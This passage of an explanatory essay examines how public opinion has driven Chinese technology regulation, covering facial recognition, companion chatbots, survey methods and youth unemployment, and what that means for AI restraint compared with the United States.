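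Public opinion in China helped bring about restrictions where it was directed at companies, whose hold on personal data the party also wanted to reduce. Police cameras remain in place there, whereas San Francisco's facial recognition ban covered the police but not private companies.

Public pressure had less influence on China's rules for human-like AI, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. China published a draft on 27 December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no highly publicised cases of harm in China at the time of the draft. Participants in Chinese policy discussions instead often cited an American lawsuit involving the chatbot company Character.ai.

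China's government had its own reasons for cracking down on chatbot romances. Matt Sheehan told The Wall Street Journal that officials dislike the idea of chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market", according to Fox Business' *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens*. They also worry about addiction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have removed or restricted companion features. Notebookcheck reports that users are divided, and some say the chatbots helped them through loneliness or grief.

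### What Chinese surveys can show

Chinese people appear far more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole.

Some people may also give the answer that seems safe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means hiding what you really want because of social or political pressure. Researchers try to get around it with a *list experiment*. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed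 their own view of it.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was only 50% to 70% in list experiments, where respondents report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. This method may understate support, though. Timothy Frye and colleagues used it to measure Putin's popularity and found signs that longer lists can lower the count even when the added statement isn't sensitive.

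Subtracting 30 points from the Ipsos figure would be wrong, because calling a chatbot unhelpful is much less dangerous than criticising the party. Criticising police cameras is closer in risk to criticising the party. People can also approve of a system because they don't know what it does. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) found that Chinese students supported the country's social credit systems less after learning that the state could use them for repression.

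### Jobs as a source of pressure

Unemployment may give China's Communist Party a stronger reason to restrain AI. In June 2023 the official jobless rate for city residents aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3%. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a method that excludes students. The rate under that method was 18.9% in August 2025. Slow growth and record numbers of graduates explain much of this unemployment, so the figures aren't evidence that AI has destroyed jobs.

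The Chinese government is promoting AI throughout the economy. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained about Baidu's driverless cars in 2024, but the service kept growing. Officials have been more willing to protect individual workers. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company couldn't dismiss a man simply because AI had taken over his work. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace people but don't limit what AI can do.

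### Fast, narrow and getting weaker

| Case | Time from outcry to official action | The government's own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant | 1 day after the march | Calm in one city |
| Zero-COVID | 12 days | A failing and expensive policy |
| Delivery algorithms | 10 months to guidance, almost 18 to binding rules | Control over large platforms |
| Facial recognition | Almost 2 years to court limits, over 5 to national rules | Control over companies' data |
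| Human-like AI | No major domestic outcry | Birth rate and addiction |

The quickest responses were to cancel or end something, which an official can do with an announcement. Writing rules for AI took months or years in China too. These cases make public opinion look more effective than it is, because censors help hide the campaigns that failed.

AI may further weaken public opinion's influence. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Good weather usually brings more protests, but the increase was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology. If officials no longer fear a crowd, the ten-point rise in response rate that a hint of collective action produced in the county experiment could disappear. Officials would still fear their superiors, so they would answer some complaints,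 but only about problems the leadership wanted to hear about.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Chinese companies have had to change delivery algorithms, register recommendation systems and remove popular chatbot features. Since 2023 they have also needed official clearance before offering many chatbots to the public, a requirement American developers don't face. Opponents of strict AI rules in democracies often argue that China would race ahead, but these cases contradict any assumption that its companies are unrestrained.

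None of these rules was written to slow the training of more capable models, however, and Chinese citizens have no dependable way to demand that. If the United States limited training, it couldn't rely on Chinese public opinion to produce a matching limit. That would take an agreement with the Chinese government, or a decision by the party that such models threaten its control. The party might well reach that conclusion, given how it treats anything that organises people outside its supervision. It could impose a limit quickly but also reverse it just as quickly, so other countries would need a way to check that the limit was still in force.

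The argument about China is weakest against rules that barely slow anyone down. An American developer loses little of its lead by reporting a serious incident or letting an auditor inspect its safeguards.
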